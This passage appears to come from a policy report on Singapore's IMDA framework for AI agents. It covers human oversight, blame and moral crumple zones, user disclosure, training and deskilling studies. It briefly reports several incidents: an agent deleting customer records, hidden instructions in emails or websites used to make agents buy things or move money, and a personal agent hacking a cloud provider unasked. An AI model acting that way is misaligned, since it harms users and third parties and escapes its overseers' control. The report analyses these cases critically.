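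The retailer's leaders had permitted this use of the agent and, perhaps without meaning to, had left one person to review 200 requests a day. If they had asked, as Dayos did, whether a person could realistically review each type of action, they might have banned deletions, hired another reviewer or at least required daily backups.

The engineer's approval was one of several decisions that led to the loss, and most of the others came earlier. The retailer is answerable to the 3,000 customers in any case, and has to tell them what happened and honour warranties they can no longer prove.

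### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame a human operator who had only limited control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a person in a moral crumple zone absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

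One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought the system had too much water, when it had too little. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, and the reading they relied on was misleading. Managers had also ignored problems with the filters for weeks. In early headlines, the press nonetheless blamed human error, meaning error by the operators and not by the people who designed the control room.

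The engineer was in a similar position, because she acted on a screen that left out what she most needed to know. A feature that Tesla proposed in 2015 is an even closer parallel. The car would plan an automatic lane change, and the driver would "sign off" on it by tapping the turn signal, which would make it the driver's decision.

Elish objects that attention in these cases goes to the operator's mistake rather than to people who had as much control or more. She does not claim that the operators are blameless, and those at Three Mile Island did make the accident worse. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking down, possibly at a video. The software had also failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's automatic braking was off. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

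Her argument is about how the public assigns blame, mostly in the United States, and not about legal liability. She also does not find a moral crumple zone in every accident. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. By the time the public heard about it, months of inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. This suggests that a company should investigate before it names anyone as responsible.

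With AI agents, approval records could make the problem worse. The retailer's log contains the engineer's name, the time and the word "approved". It probably doesn't record who decided to leave linked records out of the summary. The indicators IMDA suggests for auditing oversight, override rates and response times, also measure the reviewers and not the people who design the requests. After the accident, the retailer could use the engineer's short response times as evidence against her, even though its own staffing made them necessary.

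### Green's objection to oversight rules

Elish is concerned about unfair blame after an accident. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy, questions whether rules requiring human oversight should reassure anyone. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies and argued that they have two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot provide the oversight that the policies require. Second, the policies therefore legitimise faulty or controversial systems without fixing them, and allow vendors and agencies to "shirk accountability" for the harm those systems cause.

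Green has since given an everyday example, Google's spam protection for Gmail, in Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). He notes that the people overseeing it have many cases and a tight schedule, and may not be good at judging whether to ban an account.

The second flaw is more serious for the retailer. Its directors might have refused to let an agent delete live customer records unsupervised, then agreed once someone added an approval step. If the engineer could not catch the agent's errors, the step changed the directors' decision but did little to reduce the risk. Without it, they would have kept the ban and been better off.

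Green proposes to replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. A government agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes would work. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if the public approved.

### How far the framework answers the critics

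IMDA's framework does not discuss Elish or Green, but its recommendations suggest a reply to them. The organisation stays accountable whatever the reviewer does, so it cannot tell its customers to hold the reviewer responsible instead. Before it asks for any approval, it should decide whether the task suits an agent and limit the agent's access, so that approval is not the only safeguard. It should then audit whether the approvals work rather than assume that people can oversee the agent.

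The point about accountability holds well for people outside the company, because the retailer owes its 3,000 customers an answer even if the engineer was careless. It helps the engineer less, because the retailer could compensate the customers and still dismiss her. IMDA's unconditional statement that overseers are also accountable might even help the retailer justify dismissing her. The framework would protect reviewers better if it tied their accountability to what they could know and do.

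Limiting risk in advance is the best answer to Green. If the database blocks the deletion of linked records, the customers keep their data no matter how tired the engineer is. But IMDA also recommends adding human review or more monitoring where the limits on an agent are less reliable. Reviewers may therefore get the cases that software handles worst, which are often hard for people as well.

The audits meet Green's demand only in part, because they take place after deployment. IMDA does recommend testing beforehand whether an agent stops for approval when it should, but such a test would not show whether the reviewer can judge the request, and Green would require evidence of that before deployment. If monitoring or testing reveals an anomaly, IMDA advises organisations to reassess the risks and restrict the agent further. It sets no failure rate at which they must do so, and no outsider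 has to approve their decision.

Green designed his proposal for government, and public approval of every shop's refund agent would be excessive. Public approval would be more practical for a public agency that used agents to assess social assistance applications.

Nearly all of the reply also depends on voluntary steps, which IMDA mostly introduces with "should consider" or "can include". A company could add an approval button, skip the access limits and the audits, and still describe its agent as having human oversight. Green's objection applies fully to that company but only partly to one that follows the whole framework.

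### Recent proposals for AI agents

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) accept much of this criticism and propose moving the human decision earlier. They argue that approving an agent's actions one at a time defeats the purpose of using it, while reviewing overall patterns may reveal harm too late. Under their proposal, the person in charge, whom they call the principal, would set an agenda before the agent starts. It would contain rules, constraints, values and the conditions under which the agent must hand a decision back. Afterwards the principal would inspect the records and revise the agenda.

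Their example is the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. She could decide in advance that the agent may decline routine invitations but must never mention unpublished results to a journalist.

Baum and colleagues hold the principal to "strict moral answerability". She must answer for what the agent does even if she was not at fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. In the case of the lost customer records, the leaders and product managers who set the agent's limits would be answerable. The engineer would be answerable only to the extent that she helped set those limits.

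They also distinguish four ways in which the arrangement can fail, which would help the retailer's investigation:

- **Specification.** Nobody wrote a rule to keep order and warranty records.
- **Translation.** The rule existed, but the software applied it only to accounts.
- **Compliance.** The agent had the right rule and broke it.
- **Inspection.** Earlier records showed similar losses, and nobody looked at them.

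This is a philosophical proposal, and no experiment has yet shown that people write good agendas. Anticipating what an agent might do could be as hard as judging its requests, and a detailed set of rules might give leaders the same false confidence as an approval button. Baum and colleagues discuss the risk of an illusion of control. Their proposal also keeps some approvals, because the agenda must specify when the agent has to stop and ask.

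*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) also connects answerability with control. It concludes that the people who answer for an organisation's results need both discretion and a reason to fear punishment. People in a moral crumple zone have reason to fear punishment but lack discretion. By this test, the retailer should either give the engineer real discretion over the requests or stop treating her as the person who decides.

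*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) warns that blame can also fall on the agent. If regulators write as though agents decide and understand things, they may assign accountability to a subject that does not exist, leaving no one accountable. The paper calls this a moral crumple zone too, although in Elish's version a human takes the blame. It would hold the people who configure an agent strictly liable. That would usually protect a reviewer, but not an engineer who had loosened the agent's permissions herself.

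The paper also recommends relying on records the surrounding system makes at the time, not on the agent's later account of its actions. For each approval, the retailer should store both the exact request the engineer saw and the command the agent ran. An investigator could then see that the summary never mentioned the linked records.

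## What deployers should tell and teach users

Users need information while they can still avoid a mistake or challenge one. In the framework's fourth dimension, IMDA asks organisations to tell users enough to use an agent responsibly. Elsewhere, it says users should also know enough to hold the organisation accountable.

### Two kinds of user

IMDA divides end users by their relationship to the agent. Some, such as a customer who writes to the refund agent, interact with an agent that acts for an organisation. Others use an agent in their own work or oversee one, such as a programmer with a coding assistant or the clerk who approves large refunds. Organisations should give customers information, and give staff who work with an agent the same information plus training.

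Employees can be on either side of this distinction. A shop assistant who asks a human resources agent about her leave is in the same position as a customer, because the agent acts for her employer. If she also uses another agent to write product descriptions, she needs training on that one. The distinction still works if the company applies it separately to each agent she deals with.

The case is harder if one agent puts the same person in both positions. Suppose Priya, a recruiter at the retailer, uses an agent to screen job applicants, and the same agent screens her when she applies for a promotion. Her training helps because she knows the agent can misjudge unusual careers. But as an applicant she also needs someone to complain to if the agent ranks her badly, and the contact on the agent's information page may be Priya herself. Under IMDA's distinction she would receive everything on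 both lists, but the distinction does not address this conflict of interest. The retailer would have to name a second contact and keep Priya out of any approval that affects her own application.

Some people affected by an agent hardly use it. An outside applicant might email her CV to the retailer and never interact with the agent that ranks her 140th out of 200. IMDA's advice is about users, so it does not clearly cover her, although she has more at stake than most people who chat with the refund agent. The retailer should give her the same information it gives customers.

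### What customers should know

IMDA lists five subjects for people who interact with an agent. The last column shows what the retailer might tell its customers.

| Subject | IMDA's advice | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Declare in the interface that the user is dealing with an agent | A notice above the first message |
| Actions and decisions | Explain what the agent has authority to do and decide | It can pay or refuse refunds of up to 100 dollars; staff approve larger payments |
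| Data | Explain how the organisation collects, stores and uses data, and obtain consent where necessary | It reads the customer's order history and photographs, which the retailer deletes after 90 days |
| User's responsibilities | Define them clearly, for example by asking users to check the agent's information | The customer confirms the item, the amount and the account |
| Human contact | Name the people responsible for the agent | A phone number for the refunds team |

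The notice belongs in the chat window because few customers would look for it in the terms of use. IMDA advises against putting it only in separate documents. Companies can ignore this advice because, as Sylvia Lim pointed out in Parliament, no law explicitly requires the disclosure.

Customers also need to know which decisions the agent makes alone, because a customer who assumes an employee refused her claim has less reason to ask for a review.

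IMDA recommends giving users a human contact for malfunctions and for decisions they are dissatisfied with. It does not specify how quickly the contact should reply or whether they must be able to reverse a decision. A contact who can only repeat the agent's refusal is of little use. If 2% of the retailer's 2,000 daily customers ask for a person and helping each one takes ten minutes, the retailer needs nearly seven hours of staff time a day.

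The minister, Josephine Teo, went further than the framework at a panel in Davos the day before its launch. She said people should still be able to deal with humans if they wish, according to The Star's *Singapore launches framework to safeguard against rogue AI agents*. On that view, the retailer would let customers choose a person at the start, not only after something has gone wrong.

### Workday's list of what its agents cannot do

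Workday, which sells software for managing staff and finances, uses AI agents in its own human resources department. One helps screen job candidates, and another schedules interviews, orientation sessions and other events. Whenever employees use an agent, for example in Slack or Microsoft Teams, they see a notice that the tool uses AI and supports a limited range of actions.

Workday also gives users factsheets. The agents can review candidates against a job's requirements, summarise their profiles, send reminders and collect feedback after interviews. They cannot decide on hiring, promotion or succession, or initiate changes to workers' records.

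The second list makes faults easier to recognise. If an employee finds that the scheduling agent has changed her job title, she knows that something is wrong and can report it. With only a list of abilities, she might assume the change was part of a new feature. However, a factsheet does not itself prevent forbidden actions. It is unclear from Workday's account whether its software blocks them or the agents are only instructed to avoid them.

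"Cannot make hiring decisions" may also be a weaker assurance than it appears, because a low ranking can end an application before any manager reads it. A more informative factsheet would explain what happens to low-ranked applicants and who reviews their applications.

For sensitive recommendations, Workday's agents also give their reasons, including the data they considered, the main factors and any uncertainties. The list of data is probably the most useful part, since a model's stated reasons can leave out what influenced it. For example, an employee could see from the list that the agent used an old version of her CV. Workday gives no figures on how many people read the factsheets or used them to find an error.

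### An information card for chatbots

IMDA's *Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots*, released in July 2026, give more detailed advice on disclosure. The voluntary guidelines recommend a "chatbot info card", a single page similar to a medicine label. IMDA interviewed chatbot users in Singapore and organised the card around four questions: what the chatbot can and cannot do, how reliable and safe it is, what happens to users' data, and how to report a problem.

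IMDA wants at least one substantive answer to each question. A warning that the chatbot makes factual errors, and that users should verify its answers before relying on them for important decisions, would count. "We take safety seriously" would not. Users should see a short safety statement and a link to the card when they first open the chatbot, and should be able to find the card easily afterwards. IMDA suggests writing the card at about secondary school level and updating it when the chatbot's abilities or risks change significantly.

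The guidelines cover chatbots that customers or the public use, including those for customer service, so they apply to the refund agent if customers chat with it. They exclude chatbots used only internally, such as Priya's screening tool. IMDA acknowledges that agentic assistants "may not fit neatly" into its categories. It tells deployers to consider how consequential the use is, for example whether the chatbot answers questions or takes actions for the user.

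The minimum leaves an important gap for agents, because the retailer's card could say that the chatbot answers questions about returns without mentioning that it also refuses refunds. The retailer could fill this gap by also following the framework, which specifically recommends disclosing actions and decisions. The chatbot guidelines are better on complaints, as they suggest telling users when the company will acknowledge a report, how it will investigate and how it will inform them of the outcome.

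Google, Meta, the banks DBS and OCBC, Singapore Airlines and the health technology agency Synapxe plan to introduce cards within 12 months, according to the newspaper Tabla. DBS already tells users of its two chatbots that they are dealing with generative AI and offers them a human operator.

The MP Cassandra Lee asked whether the government would make basic disclosures compulsory for sensitive uses, such as those involving healthcare, children or personal data. MDDI (2026) replied on 8 September that the guidelines were a "voluntary baseline" and that any further steps would depend on the factors it had given Alex Yeo in July.

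### Who should do the double-checking

IMDA's example of a user's responsibility is to "double-check all information provided by the agent". Read literally, this could move the retailer's work onto its customers. If each of the 2,000 people who ask for a refund every day spent three minutes checking the agent's messages, they would spend 100 hours in total, compared with the 67 hours the retailer's staff would need to approve every action. The customers would also be unpaid and have less information than the staff.

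A company could also use the instruction as an excuse, answering a complaint by saying that it had told the customer to check. The Canadian tribunal rejected a similar idea in the Air Canada case, where it did not expect a passenger to compare one part of the airline's website with another.

In IMDA's defence, the framework leaves accountability with the deployer and its overseers even when customers are asked to check something, so the retailer still has to correct a wrong refund that the customer failed to notice. Customers can also be sure of things that the retailer cannot, such as which of two kettles arrived broken or whether the bank account on the screen is theirs.

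This is a good reason to ask customers to check some things, but not everything. When the faulty price service reported 40 dollars for a 90-dollar kettle, a customer might have caught the error if the agent had told her, "You paid 40 dollars, so your refund is 40 dollars," but she could hardly have caught it from a message saying only that her refund was on its way. The retailer should show customers the few facts they know best and ask them to confirm those. It should check prices and policies itself, because it holds the receipts and wrote the policies.

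The chatbot guidelines come closer to this approach. They suggest that companies explain when users should verify an answer independently and what safeguards the company has applied. General advice to verify makes more sense when no company knows how someone will use the result. CSA and IMDA's *Safe & Secure Use of Generative AI for Individuals*, for instance, tells people to verify AI content before using or sharing it. A student who puts a chatbot's claim in an essay is the only person who can check it first.

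Even sensible warnings have limited effect. In the trial in Pakistan, doctors with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when they received flawed advice. A customer who reads one line in a chat window gets far less preparation than those doctors did.

### What employees should learn

Employees who use an agent in their work should learn more than its customers. IMDA recommends teaching them about:

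- **Suitable uses.** They should know where the agent helps and where to avoid it, for example with confidential data.
- **Instructions.** "Sort out this complaint" leaves the refund agent to guess. "Refund the purchase price to the original card, and stop if the order is more than 30 days old" does not.
- **Range of actions.** A clerk who thinks the agent only drafts emails may be careless about a request that also makes it send them.
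- **Failure modes.** Agents may hallucinate, meaning that they invent facts, or get stuck in a loop after an error. A refund agent in a loop might keep retrying a payment that had already gone through.
- **Reporting.** When employees override an agent or find a mistake, they need a way to tell the people who maintain it.

Users can easily neglect to report a mistake because correcting it feels like enough. A clerk might correct ten refunds a day because the agent has misread the returns deadline for furniture, but customers whose refunds are too small for her to review would still get the wrong answer. If she reports the problem once, the product team can correct the agent's instructions for everyone.

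IMDA also recommends refresher courses on new features and common mistakes. A single course at launch would soon be out of date, since the supplier may change the model or add a tool. Clerks who approve payments also need the more specific training for reviewers.

### Reading a workflow before it becomes code

Ant International, a payments and financial technology company, is trying a different way to give employees control. It is testing a tool with which they design their own agents, even if they cannot program:

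1. The employee describes the goal in ordinary language.
2. The tool drafts a specification, called a HopSpec, that sets out the steps and constraints in plain text.
3. The employee reads and revises it, perhaps with a compliance officer or another expert.
4. Once the employee confirms the workflow, the tool converts it into code that can run repeatedly.

If the task has no established procedure, the tool suggests ways to do it and gives each a confidence score. Ant's example is detecting reverse shell attacks, in which malicious code makes a computer connect outwards to an attacker. Such a connection can look normal, and the code can take many forms. A security analyst might start by asking whether any outgoing connections look suspicious. The tool then proposes a procedure for checking file names, file locations and destination addresses, and the analyst refines it.

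The finished workflow also checks its own results. It can try to reconstruct the original task from the answer, compare the answer with those of other language models, and test whether the format is right. The user gets a notice when the agent retries after a failed check, and the workflow ends after a set number of failures.

This arrangement lets the analyst study one document without hurrying, which is easier than assessing hundreds of separate actions, and requires the analyst to think through how the job works. But the computer runs code converted from the text the analyst confirms, so a faulty conversion could still produce a bad agent from a correct specification.

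An analyst can also approve a specification without noticing what it leaves out. For example, an attacker might give the malicious file an ordinary name and use a familiar-looking address. Someone who had investigated such attacks by hand might add a check for this, but a newcomer might not think of it. Ant reports no figures on how often users improve the specifications or miss a flaw.

### Tradecraft and business continuity

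IMDA is concerned about agents taking over the entry-level tasks on which new staff usually learn. Employees may then lose basic operational knowledge, which IMDA calls "tradecraft", and nobody may know how to do the work manually when the agent breaks down. IMDA advises organisations to identify the core capabilities of each job and provide enough training and practice for people to keep them.

Experienced staff may forget skills that new staff may never learn. A clerk who calculated refunds for ten years could probably relearn the work in a few days. Someone hired after the agent was introduced might never have calculated one, and would also struggle to judge whether the agent's calculations were right.

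To maintain continuity, the retailer needs enough staff as well as skilled staff. If handling a refund manually takes six minutes, 2,000 requests a day would need 200 hours of work, or 25 full-time clerks. A retailer that has kept only three clerks needs to train them and also plan which customers they would help first.

### What "Generative AI at Work" found

IMDA supports its warning about skill loss with one example, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), which The Quarterly Journal of Economics published in 2025. The study followed 5,172 customer support workers at a large software company as it introduced an AI assistant. The assistant suggested replies during customer chats, and workers could use, edit or ignore them.

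With the assistant, workers resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, while the most skilled were no more productive and the quality of their work fell slightly. Workers with two months' experience who had the assistant did as well as workers with more than six months' experience who did not.

To test whether these gains depended on having the assistant available, Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at outages, when the software stopped making suggestions for a few minutes to a few hours. Workers were faster during outages than before they ever used the assistant, which suggests they had not lost their skills. Those who had used it for only a month were not much faster than before, but those who had used it for three months were. The improvement appeared among workers who had followed many of the suggestions from the start, not among those who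 often ignored them.

So the study found signs of learning, the opposite of the effect IMDA cites it for. But the evidence from outages is not very strong. Outages were rare, the estimates were noisy, and customers may have had different problems during them. The researchers could measure how long each chat lasted but not whether the worker solved the problem, and a worker who has become careless may also finish quickly.

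The results for the best workers are closer to IMDA's concern. These workers followed more of the assistant's suggestions over time, although the suggestions slightly lowered the quality of their work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant may have distracted them or tempted them to take the easier option. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a randomised experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, found a similar pattern. Customers' ratings rose most for the workers who started with the lowest ratings and fell for those who started with the highest. Neither result shows that the best workers lost skill, because both studies measured work done with the assistant available. The Alibaba study leaves the long-term effect on skills to future research.

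Experiments that measure only speed cannot settle the question either. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention one in which programmers finished a task twice as quickly with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. An employer cannot infer from that result how well they would program without it a year later.

### Evidence from colonoscopy

Colonoscopy provides a more direct test of skill loss, because clinics can compare how well doctors find bowel growths without AI before and after they have used it. *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study with direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland had performed without AI, comparing the three months before their clinics introduced a detection system with the three months after.

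*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway before they had AI, while they had it and after it was removed. The table shows how often doctors in Norway and Poland found a growth when they worked without AI. The Polish study counted adenomas, which can become cancerous, and the Norwegian one counted polyps of at least five millimetres.

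| Doctors | Before using AI | After using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 36.3% |

The Polish doctors found adenomas in about a fifth fewer colonoscopies, which could matter a great deal to patients. But the study had no comparison group, so a change in the patients or the season might explain part of the drop.

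Pedersen and colleagues found no significant loss or gain of skill. With AI, the less experienced doctors found polyps in 39.5% of colonoscopies, and the rate fell partway back when they stopped using it. The remaining difference almost vanished when the researchers accounted for which doctor had performed each procedure. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, so their results are uncertain.

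The two studies conflict less than they seem to. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the data are compatible with a change in the odds of finding a polyp from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. The best estimate from Poland was a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma, with a plausible range of 11% to 47%. The Norwegian trial is therefore evidence against a loss as large as the Polish estimate, but it does not rule out a smaller one.

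Learning with AI may even help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found, in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, that trainees who had learned with a detection system performed better in later colonoscopies. The study included only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could account for much of the difference.

In all these studies, people kept doing the work themselves, with support workers still writing to customers and doctors still searching the bowel. The retailer's clerks, however, do not see the refunds that the agent pays on its own, so they lose that practice entirely. Skill loss may well be more likely there, but these studies did not test it.

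The retailer can take precautions without waiting for better evidence. Each clerk could handle ten refunds a month from start to finish, and new clerks could work out their own answer before seeing the agent's. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research in which students learned more when they tried mathematics problems before seeing a language model's answers. Before it introduces the agent, the retailer should also record how fast and accurate its clerks are, so that it can compare their later performance with that baseline.

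### When there is no employer

People who install a personal AI agent have no product team to test it and no employer to train them. The government's advisory of 6 November 2026 is for these users. It followed the Singapore launch of Muse, a consumer agent from Meta that can connect to email, calendars, and shopping and travel services, according to Lee's *Singapore authorities urge strict limits on AI agent autonomy* (2026). The agencies warn that "you cannot treat them like human assistants" by giving agents the same broad access and trust.

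Their advice has five parts:

- **Limit access.** Users should connect only the accounts an agent needs, perhaps starting with a secondary email account. They should avoid connecting banking, government and healthcare accounts. An agent that can read an inbox may also be able to read the one-time passwords that arrive there.
- **Control important actions.** Users should set permissions in the agent's settings and in those of the connected services, because agents may not consistently follow instructions in a chat.
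- **Understand how the provider uses information.** Many agents build profiles of their users and their users' contacts. Users should check what the provider keeps and shares, and delete anything inaccurate or unwanted.
- **Watch for scams.** Criminals can hide instructions in websites, emails or calendar invitations to make an agent buy something or transfer money.
- **Consider other people.** Users should say when an agent wrote or sent a message, and should not tell it to bypass paywalls or login requirements, as AsiaOne reports.

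If something goes wrong, users should stop the agent, disconnect the affected accounts and look for changes they did not make. An email forwarding rule, for instance, could keep sending private messages to a criminal after the agent is stopped. The agencies advise saving the activity records before deleting suspicious memories or add-ons. Those records may be the only evidence of what happened.

This advice would have only partly helped Alice, whose agent hacked a cloud provider while she slept. It would have warned her not to rely on a written instruction telling the agent to ask before acting. But she never gave the agent permission to enter the provider's servers, so there may have been no setting for her to switch off. Only the company that supplied the agent could have tested whether it tended to break into other systems.

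The objection about double-checking is therefore stronger for personal agents. Users have to choose the permissions, watch for scams and investigate faults, and they may be liable for what the agent does. The provider chooses the default settings and knows more about how the agent fails. Defaults of read-only access and one-time approvals would protect people who never read the advisory.

Personal agents can also affect their users' employers. Suppose a clerk at the retailer connects hers to her work email so that it can organise her day. It can now read customers' complaints, addresses and bank details, and may send them to a provider with which the retailer has no contract. The retailer still has to protect that data, even though it didn't choose the agent and may not know about it. The advisory tells users to check with their employer before connecting a work account. The retailer should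 tell its staff clearly in advance whether they may do this, and block unapproved connections to its email system.
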